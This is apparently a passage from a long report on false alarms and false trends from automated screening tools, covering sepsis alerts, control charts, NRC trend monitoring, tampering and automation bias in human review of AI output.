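The new version was clearly better than the old one, which had a yield of 7 to 14 percent at the same sensitivity. But the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, even though each health system had tuned the model to its own patients. A plant that copies another plant's threshold could easily get far more misses or false alarms than it expected.

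The last two rows differ so much because one counts visits and the other counts alerts. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. A visit counts as one success if the patient's score ever crosses the threshold before sepsis begins, whereas each alert counts as a success only if sepsis follows within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues found the same gap in Boston, where there were 6 false alerts per true one when they counted patients and 24 when they counted predictions. Reviewers experience the second figure. The two figures are the same for a tool that scores each condition report once, but they could be very far apart for one that checks a pump's sensors every second, and a vendor could truthfully quote the better one.

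Computer security has an even lower base rate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organization in which about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At one in 10,000, even six-minute checks would take 1,000 hours per attack found, so people can't check the alerts one by one.

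The best-known case in maintenance is the F-35 fighter, whose logistics software, ALIS, includes a diagnostic system that tells mechanics what to repair. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said* reports that Representative Michael Turner, after visiting mechanics at a Florida air base, told a hearing that 80 percent of the system's positives were false. The Navy's acquisition chief called false positives a "very real concern". If Turner's figure means that four flags in five were wrong, the system was right no less often than the sepsis alert. But a mechanic may need hours and some disassembly to show that a part is healthy. Turner was repeating what he had heard on the visit, so his figure is much weaker evidence than the hospital studies.

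### Delay and damage

The easiest effect of false alarms to measure is the time reviewers spend on them. False alarms also delay work on real problems waiting in the queue. Such delays can be deadly in medicine, where each hour before treatment for sepsis is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

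The wait for review can grow much faster than the number of false alarms. Suppose the tool's 590 flags arrive at random over a year, about 11 a week, and the reviewers can handle 12 a week on average. That leaves them little spare time to catch up after a busy week, and in the standard model of such a queue a flag waits about ten days on average before anyone looks at it. If the plant halved its false alarms, the average wait would fall to less than one day. One more false alarm therefore does little harm when reviewers have time to spare and much more when they are nearly fully occupied, whereas the cost rule assumes that every false alarm has the same cost.

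The third cost is harm to healthy equipment. The classic evidence comes from the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command in the Second World War, where the biologist C. H. Waddington worked on operational research. The command inspected its aircraft after every 50 hours of flying. Unscheduled repairs were most frequent just after each inspection and became rarer until the next, the opposite of what would be expected if inspections were preventing breakdowns. This suggested that the maintenance itself was disturbing parts that had been working well.

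Those inspections were routine, but a false alarm also leads mechanics to take apart equipment that works. A mechanic who opens a sound bearing on the feedwater pump may let in dirt or fit the new seal badly. The plant also loses the use of one of its backup pumps during the work.

This risk matters most when few flags are real. In the example with 10 serious reports, the tool produces about 500 false alarms. If the plant opened up the equipment after every flag, and each needless opening had a 1 in 50 chance of leaving a new fault, it would create about 10 faults while finding 9.5. More staff wouldn't help, because they would just open the same healthy pumps sooner. Checks that involve only reading or looking don't carry this risk, so the most worrying false alarms are those that lead to hands-on work on the equipment.

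### When people stop responding

False alarms also affect how people treat later true ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues had students do a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true.

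If reviewers treated the 590 flags in the first example like this, they would follow up 16 percent of them. If they picked those at random, they would reach only about 15 of the 95 serious reports the tool had found, although the tool's measured sensitivity would still be 95 percent. Real reviewers should do better because they can read the report before deciding, while the students had little information besides the alarm.

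A field study supports that more hopeful view. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analyzed nearly 500 warnings of possible collisions at American air traffic control centers, 45 percent of them false. Controllers at centers with more false warnings ignored more of them, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers ignored true warnings or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had their own view of the traffic, so they didn't depend on the alarm and had often redirected an aircraft before it came. An engineer who knows the pump is in a similar position, but one reading the four-hundredth flag of the month about unfamiliar equipment is closer to the students.

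Security analysts, whose alerts are almost all false, describe more drastic habits. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts write rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, or skim the list by severity and rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign. These habits leave blind spots that a skilled attacker can use. The evidence comes mostly from analysts' own accounts, so it is better evidence that the habits exist than of how many attacks they let through.

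Hospitals often let staff mute an alert for some hours after a false one. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but left the yield low. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence and found that the software's chance of ranking a patient who was about to develop sepsis above one who wasn't fell from 62 to 53 percent, when guessing would give 50. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and that muting it also hides the alerts closer to onset. A pump can fail in the same way, giving a few odd readings that lead to nothing and then developing a real fault while the alarm is muted.

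## False trends: how chance and changed reporting look like a worsening plant

A plant can spend months investigating a trend that doesn't exist, even when every report behind it is accurate. In the earlier oil-leak example, a group that averaged three reports a month suddenly had seven. Suppose all seven described separate, real leaks. If the pumps, seals and maintenance were the same as before, the rise was still a *false trend*, one that comes from chance or from changes in reporting or coding. An engineer can identify a false alarm by inspecting the pump, but inspecting all seven pumps wouldn't reveal the false trend, because the mistake is in the comparison between months.

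### Common and special causes

Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the American telephone industry, devised the standard tool for this problem, the *control chart*, in the 1920s. He distinguished the variation that a stable process always produces from variation with a specific cause that somebody could find. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who popularized Shewhart's work, called the sources of the first kind *common causes* and those of the second *special causes*. Leak counts at an unchanged plant rise and fall because of many small influences, which are common causes, whereas a bad batch of seals is a special cause.

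An adverse trend and stable but poor performance call for different responses. Prevette (2009) points out in *Navigating a Quality Route to a National Safety Award* that correcting an adverse trend usually means finding what changed and restoring the earlier state. A stable process that performs badly has no such change to find. A plant that considers three leaks a month too many has to improve its pumps or its maintenance, and it will learn more from three years of leaks than from the latest seven leaks.

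A control chart plots each month's count around a center line at the long-run average, with limits usually three standard deviations above and below it. If events occur independently at a constant average rate, their counts follow the *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average (Iowa State University, *IE 361 Module 30*, 2015). For leak reports averaging three a month, the upper limit is 3 + 3√3, or about 8.2, so a month with seven would not be flagged. If nothing at the plant has changed, 3.4 percent of months will still have seven or more reports, and the cruder rule from the earlier example, which flags any month with at least twice the average, will flag 8.4 percent of months.

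Control charts can also reveal real changes that other displays hide. *Control-Chart Dashboards* (Prevette, 2007) describes a case at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State, where Prevette made such charts for the site's contractor. Some automated handling equipment failed, and workers strained their shoulders using manual tools instead. The injury rate rose above the upper control limit, but the facility was using moving averages, which react slowly because they mix new months with old ones, so corrective action came late. The nuclear industry has known about control charts since at least 2007, when INPO reprinted Hanford's guide to them for its members.

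### Checking hundreds of categories

Three-sigma limits, which are set three standard deviations from the average, rarely cause false alarms on a single chart. If the data follow a bell curve, 0.27 percent of points fall outside the limits by chance. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* converts this to an average of one false alarm every 370 points, or about one every 31 years with monthly checks.

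An advisory tool can watch every trend code and every group of similar reports. If it checks 500 stable categories a month, a test that wrongly signals 5 percent of the time will produce about 25 false trends a month. Three-sigma limits will produce about 1.35 a month, or 16 a year. Prevette created 3,000 charts and data reports for Hanford in a single month of 2006. If all of them had been charts of stable processes, about eight would have crossed a three-sigma limit by chance.

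The bell shape approximates rare events poorly. A category that averages two reports a month has an upper limit of 6.2, so seven reports cross it. The Poisson distribution gives a 0.45 percent chance of seven or more, which makes about 2.3 false rises a month among 500 such categories. The lower limit would be below zero, so no month can cross it. Moving the limit changes how long a real problem goes unnoticed. The next table compares several rules for categories that average two reports a month, assuming that the tool starts afresh after each flag.

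| Rule | False trends a month among 500 stable categories | Average time to detect a real doubling, from 2 to 4 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 5 or more reports | 26 | 2.7 months |
| Flag 7 or more (three sigma) | 2.3 | 9 months |
| Flag 7 or more, or 5 or more in two of the last three months | 4.3 | 5.3 months |
| Flag 10 or more | 0.02 | 10 years |

The third rule adds a *run rule*, which looks for patterns over several months. Run rules make a chart more sensitive to modest changes, but this one nearly doubles the number of false trends. Hanford used five run rules on top of the control limits, including one for seven points in a row on the same side of the average. On symmetric data, that rule alone gives a false signal about once in 127 points, or nearly four times a month across 500 charts. Managers at Hanford disliked seeing a chart turn from green to red without warning, so Prevette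 colored a chart yellow when it was one month away from an adverse trend. Six months in a row on the bad side of the average were enough to turn a chart yellow, and at any moment about one stable chart in 64 has had at least six.

These figures assume that somebody fixed the categories in advance. An engineer who notices a slight rise in leaks might instead look for the reason by splitting the reports by building, shift, pump model, seal supplier and so on. If she tries 20 independent splits and tests each at the 5 percent level, she has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" pattern in a plant where nothing has changed. Software that forms new groups of reports every month can also find false patterns, because it may group reports that resemble each other only by chance. A test that treats such a group as a category fixed in advance will understate how easily chance could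 have produced it.

The patent document *Automated screening, remediation, and disposition of issues in energy facilities* describes software that could show whether a condition is part of an ongoing negative trend or a short-term spike in poor performance. The reviewer also needs to consider a third possibility, that performance hasn't changed at all.

### Limiting the share of false trends

The most cautious correction divides the 5 percent by the number of categories, which keeps the chance of even one false trend in a month below 5 percent. With 500 categories, each test then has a threshold of 0.01 percent. At that threshold, a real doubling goes unnoticed for ten years on average (last row of the table).

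Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less drastic method in 1995. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged trends that are false. The user chooses a limit, such as 10 percent, and the software compares how many categories reached each count with how many would be expected to by chance. Suppose the highest counts this month, among 500 categories averaging two, were 10, 9, 9, 8, 7 and 7.

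| Count | Categories that reached it | Number expected by chance | Expected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 2.3 | 38% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.55 | 14% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.12 | 4% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 2% |

Nine is the lowest count that keeps the last column within 10 percent, so the software flags the three categories with nine or more reports. Three-sigma limits would have flagged all six. In the usual notation, the software calculates a *p-value* for each category (the probability that a stable category would have a count at least that high) and sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most (*k* ÷ *m*) × *q*, where *q* is the chosen limit, and flags the first *k* categories.

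The false discovery rate is the average share of flags that are false, or one minus the average yield, so a plant whose first check takes little work can again tolerate a looser limit. With the limit at 50 percent, the software would flag all six categories.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but trend codes overlap. When a model gives every report five codes, as Utility G's did, a chance rise in reports can raise five counts together. Counts may also vary more from month to month than the Poisson distribution implies, for example because a refueling outage brings in hundreds of extra workers who open and inspect equipment. Both problems make p-values less reliable. More importantly, the method limits only false trends caused by chance.

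### When the count changes but the plant does not

Suppose staff notice 40 minor oil leaks a month and report half of them. After a campaign that urges people to write up everything, they report 90 percent. The monthly count rises from 20 to 36, above the upper control limit of 33.4, although the pumps leak no more than before. The chart has correctly detected a special cause, which is the campaign. If a manager responds by criticizing the pump crew, they may stop reporting leaks, and the count will then fall without any drop in actual leaks. Staff can check whether the pumps are really getting worse by counting only the serious leaks, which people presumably reported before the campaign too, or by seeing whether the pumps are using more oil.

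New trend codes have a similar effect. If a plant splits "leak" into "oil leak" and "water leak", both new codes will rise from zero and the old one will drop to zero. Revising codes can also create false trends. According to slides from EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, analysts should code events weekly, then adjust the codes once reports such as cause analyses are complete. The latest months therefore have provisional codes, while older months have final ones. If investigators often add a code such as "inadequate maintenance" at that later stage, it will always seem to have become rarer recently.

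When software assigns a plant's codes, updating the software can change every count. If the old model recognized 70 percent of oil leaks and a retrained one recognizes 90 percent, the count rises by 29 percent on the day of the update. Gradual changes, such as concept drift, are harder to notice. EPRI defines *concept drift* as a slow change in the relationship between a model's input and the thing it predicts. For example, new staff might describe leaks in words that were rare in the model's training data, and the count would then decline year after year even though the pumps leaked as often as before. Running the old and new models on the same past reports shows the effect of an update, but to detect drift, somebody has to code a sample of recent reports by hand.

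Duplicate reports can also turn one event into several, like the two differently worded reports of one leak in the earlier example. Even a small count of carefully reviewed events can be inflated this way. The NRC's Industry Trends Program, which tracked safety indicators across all US reactors, recorded 13 "significant events" in fiscal year 2011, above its limit of 11. *Industry Trends Indicator Exceeded in Fiscal Year 2011* (Leeds, 2013) attributes seven of the 13 to a tornado, a windstorm and an earthquake. Each had cut off the outside power supply to a plant with two or three reactors, and the program counted each reactor separately. Counting each storm or earthquake once would have given a total of nine.

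Counts can also change late, as the 2011 figure did. In April 2012, six months after the fiscal year ended, the NRC had documented only six significant events because it was still analyzing the others. It reported the full 13 in February 2013. In the meantime, an automated tool that compared 2011 with earlier years would have shown an improvement.

### What chasing a false trend does

Investigating a false trend takes up engineers' time and may lead the plant to change something that was working. Deming called this *tampering*. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* defines it as making harmful changes in reaction to chance events.

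Deming demonstrated the harm by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target. The marbles scatter even if the funnel stays directly above the target. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) describes four ways of handling the funnel. In the second, which most people find natural, they move the funnel from its current position after each drop, by the size of the last miss and in the opposite direction.

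The effect is easy to calculate in one dimension. The random errors of successive drops are *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃, …, each with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). If nobody moves the funnel, each marble misses the target by its own error, and the variance of the misses is σ². If somebody moves the funnel after each drop to correct the miss, the steps are as follows.

1. The first marble lands at *e*₁, so the funnel moves to −*e*₁.
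2. The second marble lands at *e*₂ − *e*₁. Moving the funnel by the opposite of this puts it at −*e*₁ − (*e*₂ − *e*₁), which is −*e*₂.
3. The third marble lands at *e*₃ − *e*₂, and the pattern continues.

Each landing point is now the difference between two independent errors, so its variance is σ² + σ², or 2σ². Correcting every miss has doubled the variance and made the typical miss 41 percent larger. A technician who recalibrates a pressure gauge after every slightly high or low reading adds variation in the same way if the deviations are only measurement noise.

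Another of the four methods is to place the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed. The marbles then wander away from the target without limit. The Deming Institute compares adjustments of this sort to several management habits, including relying on history passed down between generations. A screening model could drift similarly if the plant retrained it each year on decisions that reviewers had mostly copied from the previous version.

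Some processes do benefit from adjustment, despite the funnel result. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the experiment's conditions seldom occur in continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. Whether adjustment helps depends on how well one error predicts the next. If successive errors have a correlation of ρ, the same adjustments give a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² when ρ is above one half. A tank that is too warm now will probably still be too warm in a minute, so a controller is right to cool it. If this month's excess of oil leaks came from chance, it doesn't help predict next month's count.

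### Why the corrective action seems to work

Plants often keep tampering because the results look good. Suppose a category averages four reports a month and gets nine this month. If the underlying rate is still four, the best forecast for next month is four, whether or not anyone acts. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Next month's count has a 98 percent chance of being below nine, so almost any response will seem to have helped.

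When a plant tracks many categories, chance can make useless corrective actions look effective. Among 500 stable categories that average four reports a month, about 11 will reach nine or more in a given month, with roughly 100 reports between them. Suppose the plant orders a corrective action for each. The following month, the same categories will produce about 43 reports, and reviewers may conclude that the actions cut reports by more than half. If the plant had picked half of these categories at random and left them alone, their reports would have fallen by about the same proportion. Without that comparison, the plant may keep 11 useless inspections or training courses for years and order more the next month.

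The same effect can make a harmful corrective action look like a success. If a new procedure raised the underlying rate from four to six, we would still expect the count to fall from nine to six.

### Injury rates

Companies have used small counts of incidents to manage safety for decades. The most common measure in the United States is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of work injuries per 200,000 hours worked that need more than first aid or meet certain other criteria. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 years of monthly data from ten construction companies. The researchers fitted statistical models to each company's past rates and tested how well the models predicted its later rates.

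Hallowell and colleagues concluded that changes in the rate were 96 to 98 percent random, because their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials. That figure is how often the model failed, which isn't quite the same as the share of variation due to chance. An unmeasured cause, such as a change in the type of work, would also have counted as random. But simple arithmetic shows that chance alone can change the rate a lot. A plant with 500 workers has about a million working hours a year. If it records five injuries, its rate is 1.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.43 to 2.34 by their calculation. The plant could have twice as many injuries the next year without any change in how safely people work.

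Researchers found that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rates predicted future ones reasonably well. Many of an advisory tool's categories have counts as small as the ones they studied, and few plants keep their trend codes unchanged for eight years.

Large, lasting changes are less likely to be chance. At Hanford, the injury rate fell from 5.2 in 1995 to 1.5 in 2002 and later to below 1.0. Such a long decline on a site with thousands of workers is very unlikely to be chance. But it's unclear how much the control charts contributed, because the contractor introduced other safety programs in the same years. Prevette himself writes that no number of charts on the wall will reduce injuries.

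### The NRC's Industry Trends Program

The NRC designed its Industry Trends Program to guard against false trends. The agency's manual, *Industry Trends Program* (2016), required at least four years of data before staff could declare a long-term trend. Four years covers at least two typical operating cycles, so a refueling outage would not look like a decline. For quicker warnings, the program set a *prediction limit* for each indicator. Staff chose a baseline period in which the indicator had been fairly constant, calculated the range of results chance would produce in a later year, and set the limit at the 95th percentile.

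A stable indicator should therefore cross its limit in about 5 percent of years. The manual lists 17 indicators, plus a separate index of events that could start an accident. If all 17 had been stable and had limits of this kind, they would have produced nearly one false crossing a year on average. In practice, some limits were very loose because the baselines were old. The limit for unplanned changes in reactor power was 1.30 per 7,000 hours of operation, based on data from 2001 to 2004, when the average was 1.11. By fiscal year 2015, the rate had fallen to 0.50 and could have more than doubled without crossing the limit. The old baseline therefore helped prevent false trends, but it also made real ones hard to see.

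*Fiscal Year 2015 Results of the Industry Trends Program* (Dean, 2016), the program's last annual report, shows a statistically significant rise in safety system failures over ten years, although the 2015 figure was not unusual. The trend is doubtful because the ten-year window happened to begin with the four lowest years in the indicator's 28-year history. Failures had returned to their normal level by 2010 and stayed there. Dean treats the four low years as outliers and concludes that the trend needs no industry-wide action.

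This is reasonable as a judgment that safety was not getting steadily worse, but calling the four years outliers doesn't explain them. They were significantly below the baseline, and chance rarely produces four such years in a row. Something probably changed in 2006 and changed back around 2010, perhaps in the plants or in what they reported. Dean also mentions that staff fitted both a straight and a curved trend line to each indicator and kept whichever was more significant. Trying two lines makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance, so the true rate of false trends was probably somewhat above the nominal 5 percent.

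Under the manual, staff who found an adverse trend were to look first for a few unusual plants, then for groups of plants with something in common, and finally to assess how much the trend mattered for safety. For example, a rise in unplanned shutdowns from 0.4 to 0.7 per plant per year might be statistically significant even though overall risk fell because safety systems had become more reliable. A tool that reports only statistical significance leaves the reviewer to judge how much the trend matters for safety.

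According to NRC's *Industry Trends*, the agency ended the program in 2016 because its findings had never led to regulatory action, and because bad trends would become obvious or emerge through other reviews. The program had a budget of about $535,000 a year and took half of one employee's time. The NRC watched national indicators for 15 years without acting on a false trend, but we can't tell from that record whether the program would have caught a real one in time.

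### When one report is enough

Accident investigators often find earlier reports that pointed to the danger, which seems a reason to follow up every small sign. A well-documented case began on September 24, 1977, when a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, and reduced the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and an operator found the open valve and shut it off after about 20 minutes.

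An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and he proposed clearer instructions. The company still had not sent them to its customers on March 28, 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant of similar design running near full power. Operators there also reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. John Kemeny's presidential commission described these missed warnings in its report that October.

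This warning was a single event, and no control chart flags a count of one in a category where one is unremarkable, so neither stricter nor looser statistics would have made a difference. The report mattered because it described how a common fault and a natural mistake could destroy a reactor, and other plants had the same equipment and instructions. If one report shows a credible route to serious harm, the plant should investigate it immediately, however many similar reports there are. When minor and varied reports become more frequent, the increase is often the only evidence of a problem, so it matters whether chance or a change in reporting could have produced it.

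The NRC's manual makes a similar distinction. Its example is a year with four very small leaks of reactor coolant, each at a different plant, when the prediction limit is two. Because these leaks are so rare, the agency would already have examined each one after it occurred. Exceeding the limit would then prompt staff to look for similarities among the four.

Accident histories also make small signs seem more informative than they are, because investigators search the records of plants that had accidents. Many other plants have similar reports on file and never have an accident. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between a company's rate of recordable injuries and its deaths, which suggests that a rise in minor events is often a poor guide to severe ones, although deaths were so rare that a modest association would have been hard to detect. Prevette observes that managers react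 to noise because they greatly fear being judged in hindsight for missing a change that came before an accident.

Many cases fall between Three Mile Island and a meaningless rise in a trend code. The seven oil leaks were within the control limits, but a bad batch of seals could still have caused some of them. Reading all seven reports would take about 40 minutes at six minutes each. If four of the leaks involved seals from the same delivery, that would be much better evidence of a real problem than the count, and staff would know which other pumps to check.

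## Whether the reviewer really decides

Reading all seven leak reports protects a plant from a false trend only if the engineer reading them is willing to conclude that the chart is wrong. People often rely on a tool's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. This tendency is called *automation bias*, and it leads to two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

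Errors of commission turn false alarms into wasted work. The tool in the earlier example raised 495 false alarms a year, and reviewers who wrongly accepted one in ten of them would order about 50 needless corrective actions. Errors of omission let the tool's misses through. A committee that reads every report carefully could catch most of the five serious ones the tool missed, but a committee that skims whatever has no flag probably won't. (A wrong suggestion can also cause a miss. If the tool rates a dangerous leak as minor and the reviewer agrees, that is an error of commission, but the plant ends up with a neglected leak.)

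### Trusting the tool's silence

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on research from the 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

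The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without the aid. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 percent when the true figure was 94, so knowing that a tool makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people check it.

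Still, a reviewer is right to worry less about a report that a good tool hasn't flagged. In the earlier example, 5 of the 9,410 unflagged reports were serious, or about 1 in 1,900, compared with 1 in 100 before the tool ran. But at six minutes each, he would have to read unflagged reports for 188 hours on average to find one that the tool had missed, so he would almost never see in his daily work that it misses any.

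Skitka also asked 61 students to imagine supervising a reactor while a computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating. The students saw both readings and the reliability of each, and they showed no preference for the computer. This suggests that students in the flight experiment had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and dismissing them. The students in the reactor study leaned toward shutting down the reactor, whichever source recommended it, and more strongly when a mistake could release radioactivity. They were answering hypothetical questions, so real reactor operators may behave differently. Still, if a plant blames people for missed problems but never for needless investigations, its reviewers will probably also lean toward caution and accept too many false alarms.

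### Wrong advice with convincing reasons

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 American clinicians. They were given written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. The researchers had deliberately biased one of the AI models in the study.

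| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two points of the loss, but this gain could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful effect remains possible. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another study that found little benefit. AI raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5 percent.

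Going by the rates without explanations, clinicians would still benefit on average if fewer than about one case in five came with biased predictions. But a systematic bias concentrates the harm in one kind of case, which at a plant might be terse reports.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers have fewer chances to follow a wrong answer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. A wrong prediction misled the pathologist in 12 of them, or 0.2 percent. But the model was wrong in only 120 readings, so pathologists adopted its wrong predictions about one time in ten. The low overall figure comes mostly from the model's accuracy, so a plant whose flags are mostly false can't count on the same protection.

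Language models can also show the documents behind an answer, with mixed effects. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

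Physicians were much more likely to resist bad advice when they saw no support for it in the cited sources. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, those who saw no support kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the model kept theirs in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so a physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read the source generously.

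The result still matters for tools that search license applications. A link to the source lets a reviewer catch a passage that the tool invented. The link helps less when the passage is real but the tool has misread it, as in the earlier example of an application that covered pool cooling only at the old power level.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a model that used tools in ways physicians could verify with a version that only reasoned. Physicians wrongly trusted the tool-using version 49 times and the reasoning-only version 67 times. They wrongly distrusted the tool-using version 5 times and the reasoning-only version 37 times. Seeing the steps apparently helped physicians accept right answers more than it helped them reject wrong ones, although the counts also depend on how often each version was right.

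### Slow review

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) expects human oversight to be easier in offline use because there is more time. Bye works on the Halden project, a long-running nuclear research program in Norway. He sees no regulatory concern in using language models to search past event reports, since this only helps engineers get more use out of them.

Time may not be enough, however. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper for the same July conference, argues that slow, document-heavy review has its own hazards. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organization in Washington, grants that such review has strengths, since several layers of staff examine the same application and must justify their conclusions in writing. But a written justification gives little protection if the reviewer has copied it from the tool.

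The first hazard is that, over months or years, reviewers get used to a tool that is usually right and stop sampling the evidence behind its output, much as the Ringhals analysts came to trust their screening tool within days. Long technical applications make this more tempting, because few people can keep a whole one in mind. Reviewers also lose skill if they leave routine checks to the tool, and may then be unable to tell when it has failed. Bye worries similarly about a future generation that has only ever monitored and reviewed. Finally, when a chain of reviewers shares responsibility, each may assume that somebody else has checked.

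Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review, because regulators have not yet used such tools there on a large scale. He offers the argument as a warning, and most of his evidence comes from faster-paced work. The strength of the evidence also varies by hazard. The colonoscopy study suggests that people can lose skill, but it wasn't randomized, whereas the evidence on shared responsibility comes from an experiment.

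In that experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in the same flight simulator. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, though the second also had arithmetic problems to solve. The pairs did no better than the individuals, either at noticing events that the aid failed to announce or at resisting wrong instructions. Participants missed about 31 percent of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, they would both miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in a journal article.

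The experiment also found that neither telling participants they must verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Training them about automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but left errors of omission unchanged. A second signature on a screening form may therefore add little if both people start from the same flags.

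Personal accountability might help more. Stein cites an experiment from 2000 in which it reduced both kinds of error. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Putting an engineer's name on a form imposes accountability from outside, the kind that didn't measurably help the pilots.

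Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behavior. According to Stein, pilots in the same line of research shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying they wouldn't. Reviewers who tell a manager that they check the tool's output may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

### Fewer false alarms, but harder ones

Even without automation bias, a reviewer can fail to recognize a false alarm. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, using photographs that commercial software had wrongly matched. They asked 801 people untrained in comparing faces to judge 12 pairs each, and didn't tell them what the software had concluded.

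Face-recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and declares a match above a threshold. The researchers grouped the false matches by how strict a threshold they would pass. In the loosest group, from thresholds that wrongly match between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, reviewers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches. In the strictest group, from thresholds that wrongly match between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, they accepted 21 percent. Their *d′*, which measures how well they told true matches from false ones, fell from 1.81 to 1.24. A strict threshold removes pairs that look only a little alike, and the false matches that remain are more likely to fool people too.

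The strict setting is still much safer overall. Among a million pairs of different people, a threshold with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accepted 8.5 percent of them would let 85 through. At 1 in 100,000, there are ten false matches, and reviewers who accepted 21 percent would let about two through. But an organization that raises the threshold may wrongly assume that its reviewers will still catch the same share of errors.

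These figures may overstate the difficulty, because the researchers picked the most similar pairs in each group and trained examiners would probably do better. But reviewers at work usually know that the software has declared a match, which could make them more willing to agree. Human review also had a drawback in the test, as participants failed to confirm a third of the true matches.

Something similar could happen with condition reports. A higher threshold would remove the request to repaint the floor and leave mostly reports that also sound serious to an engineer. The software matters too. In the face study, the share of false matches that people accepted varied nearly twofold among four similarly accurate algorithms. Two screening tools with the same yield could therefore create quite different amounts of needless work, depending on whether staff can recognize each tool's mistakes.

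### Whether the tool or the person goes first

Reviewers also have to notice hazards that the tool has left out. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, analyzes what happens when safety engineers start from an AI-written list. The "shadow" is the set of problems that the engineers fail to consider because of what the AI showed them.

Siddique describes four ways this can happen. The AI's categories narrow what engineers look for, and checking its findings takes time they could spend searching for others. Engineers may doubt a hazard they found themselves if the AI didn't list it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

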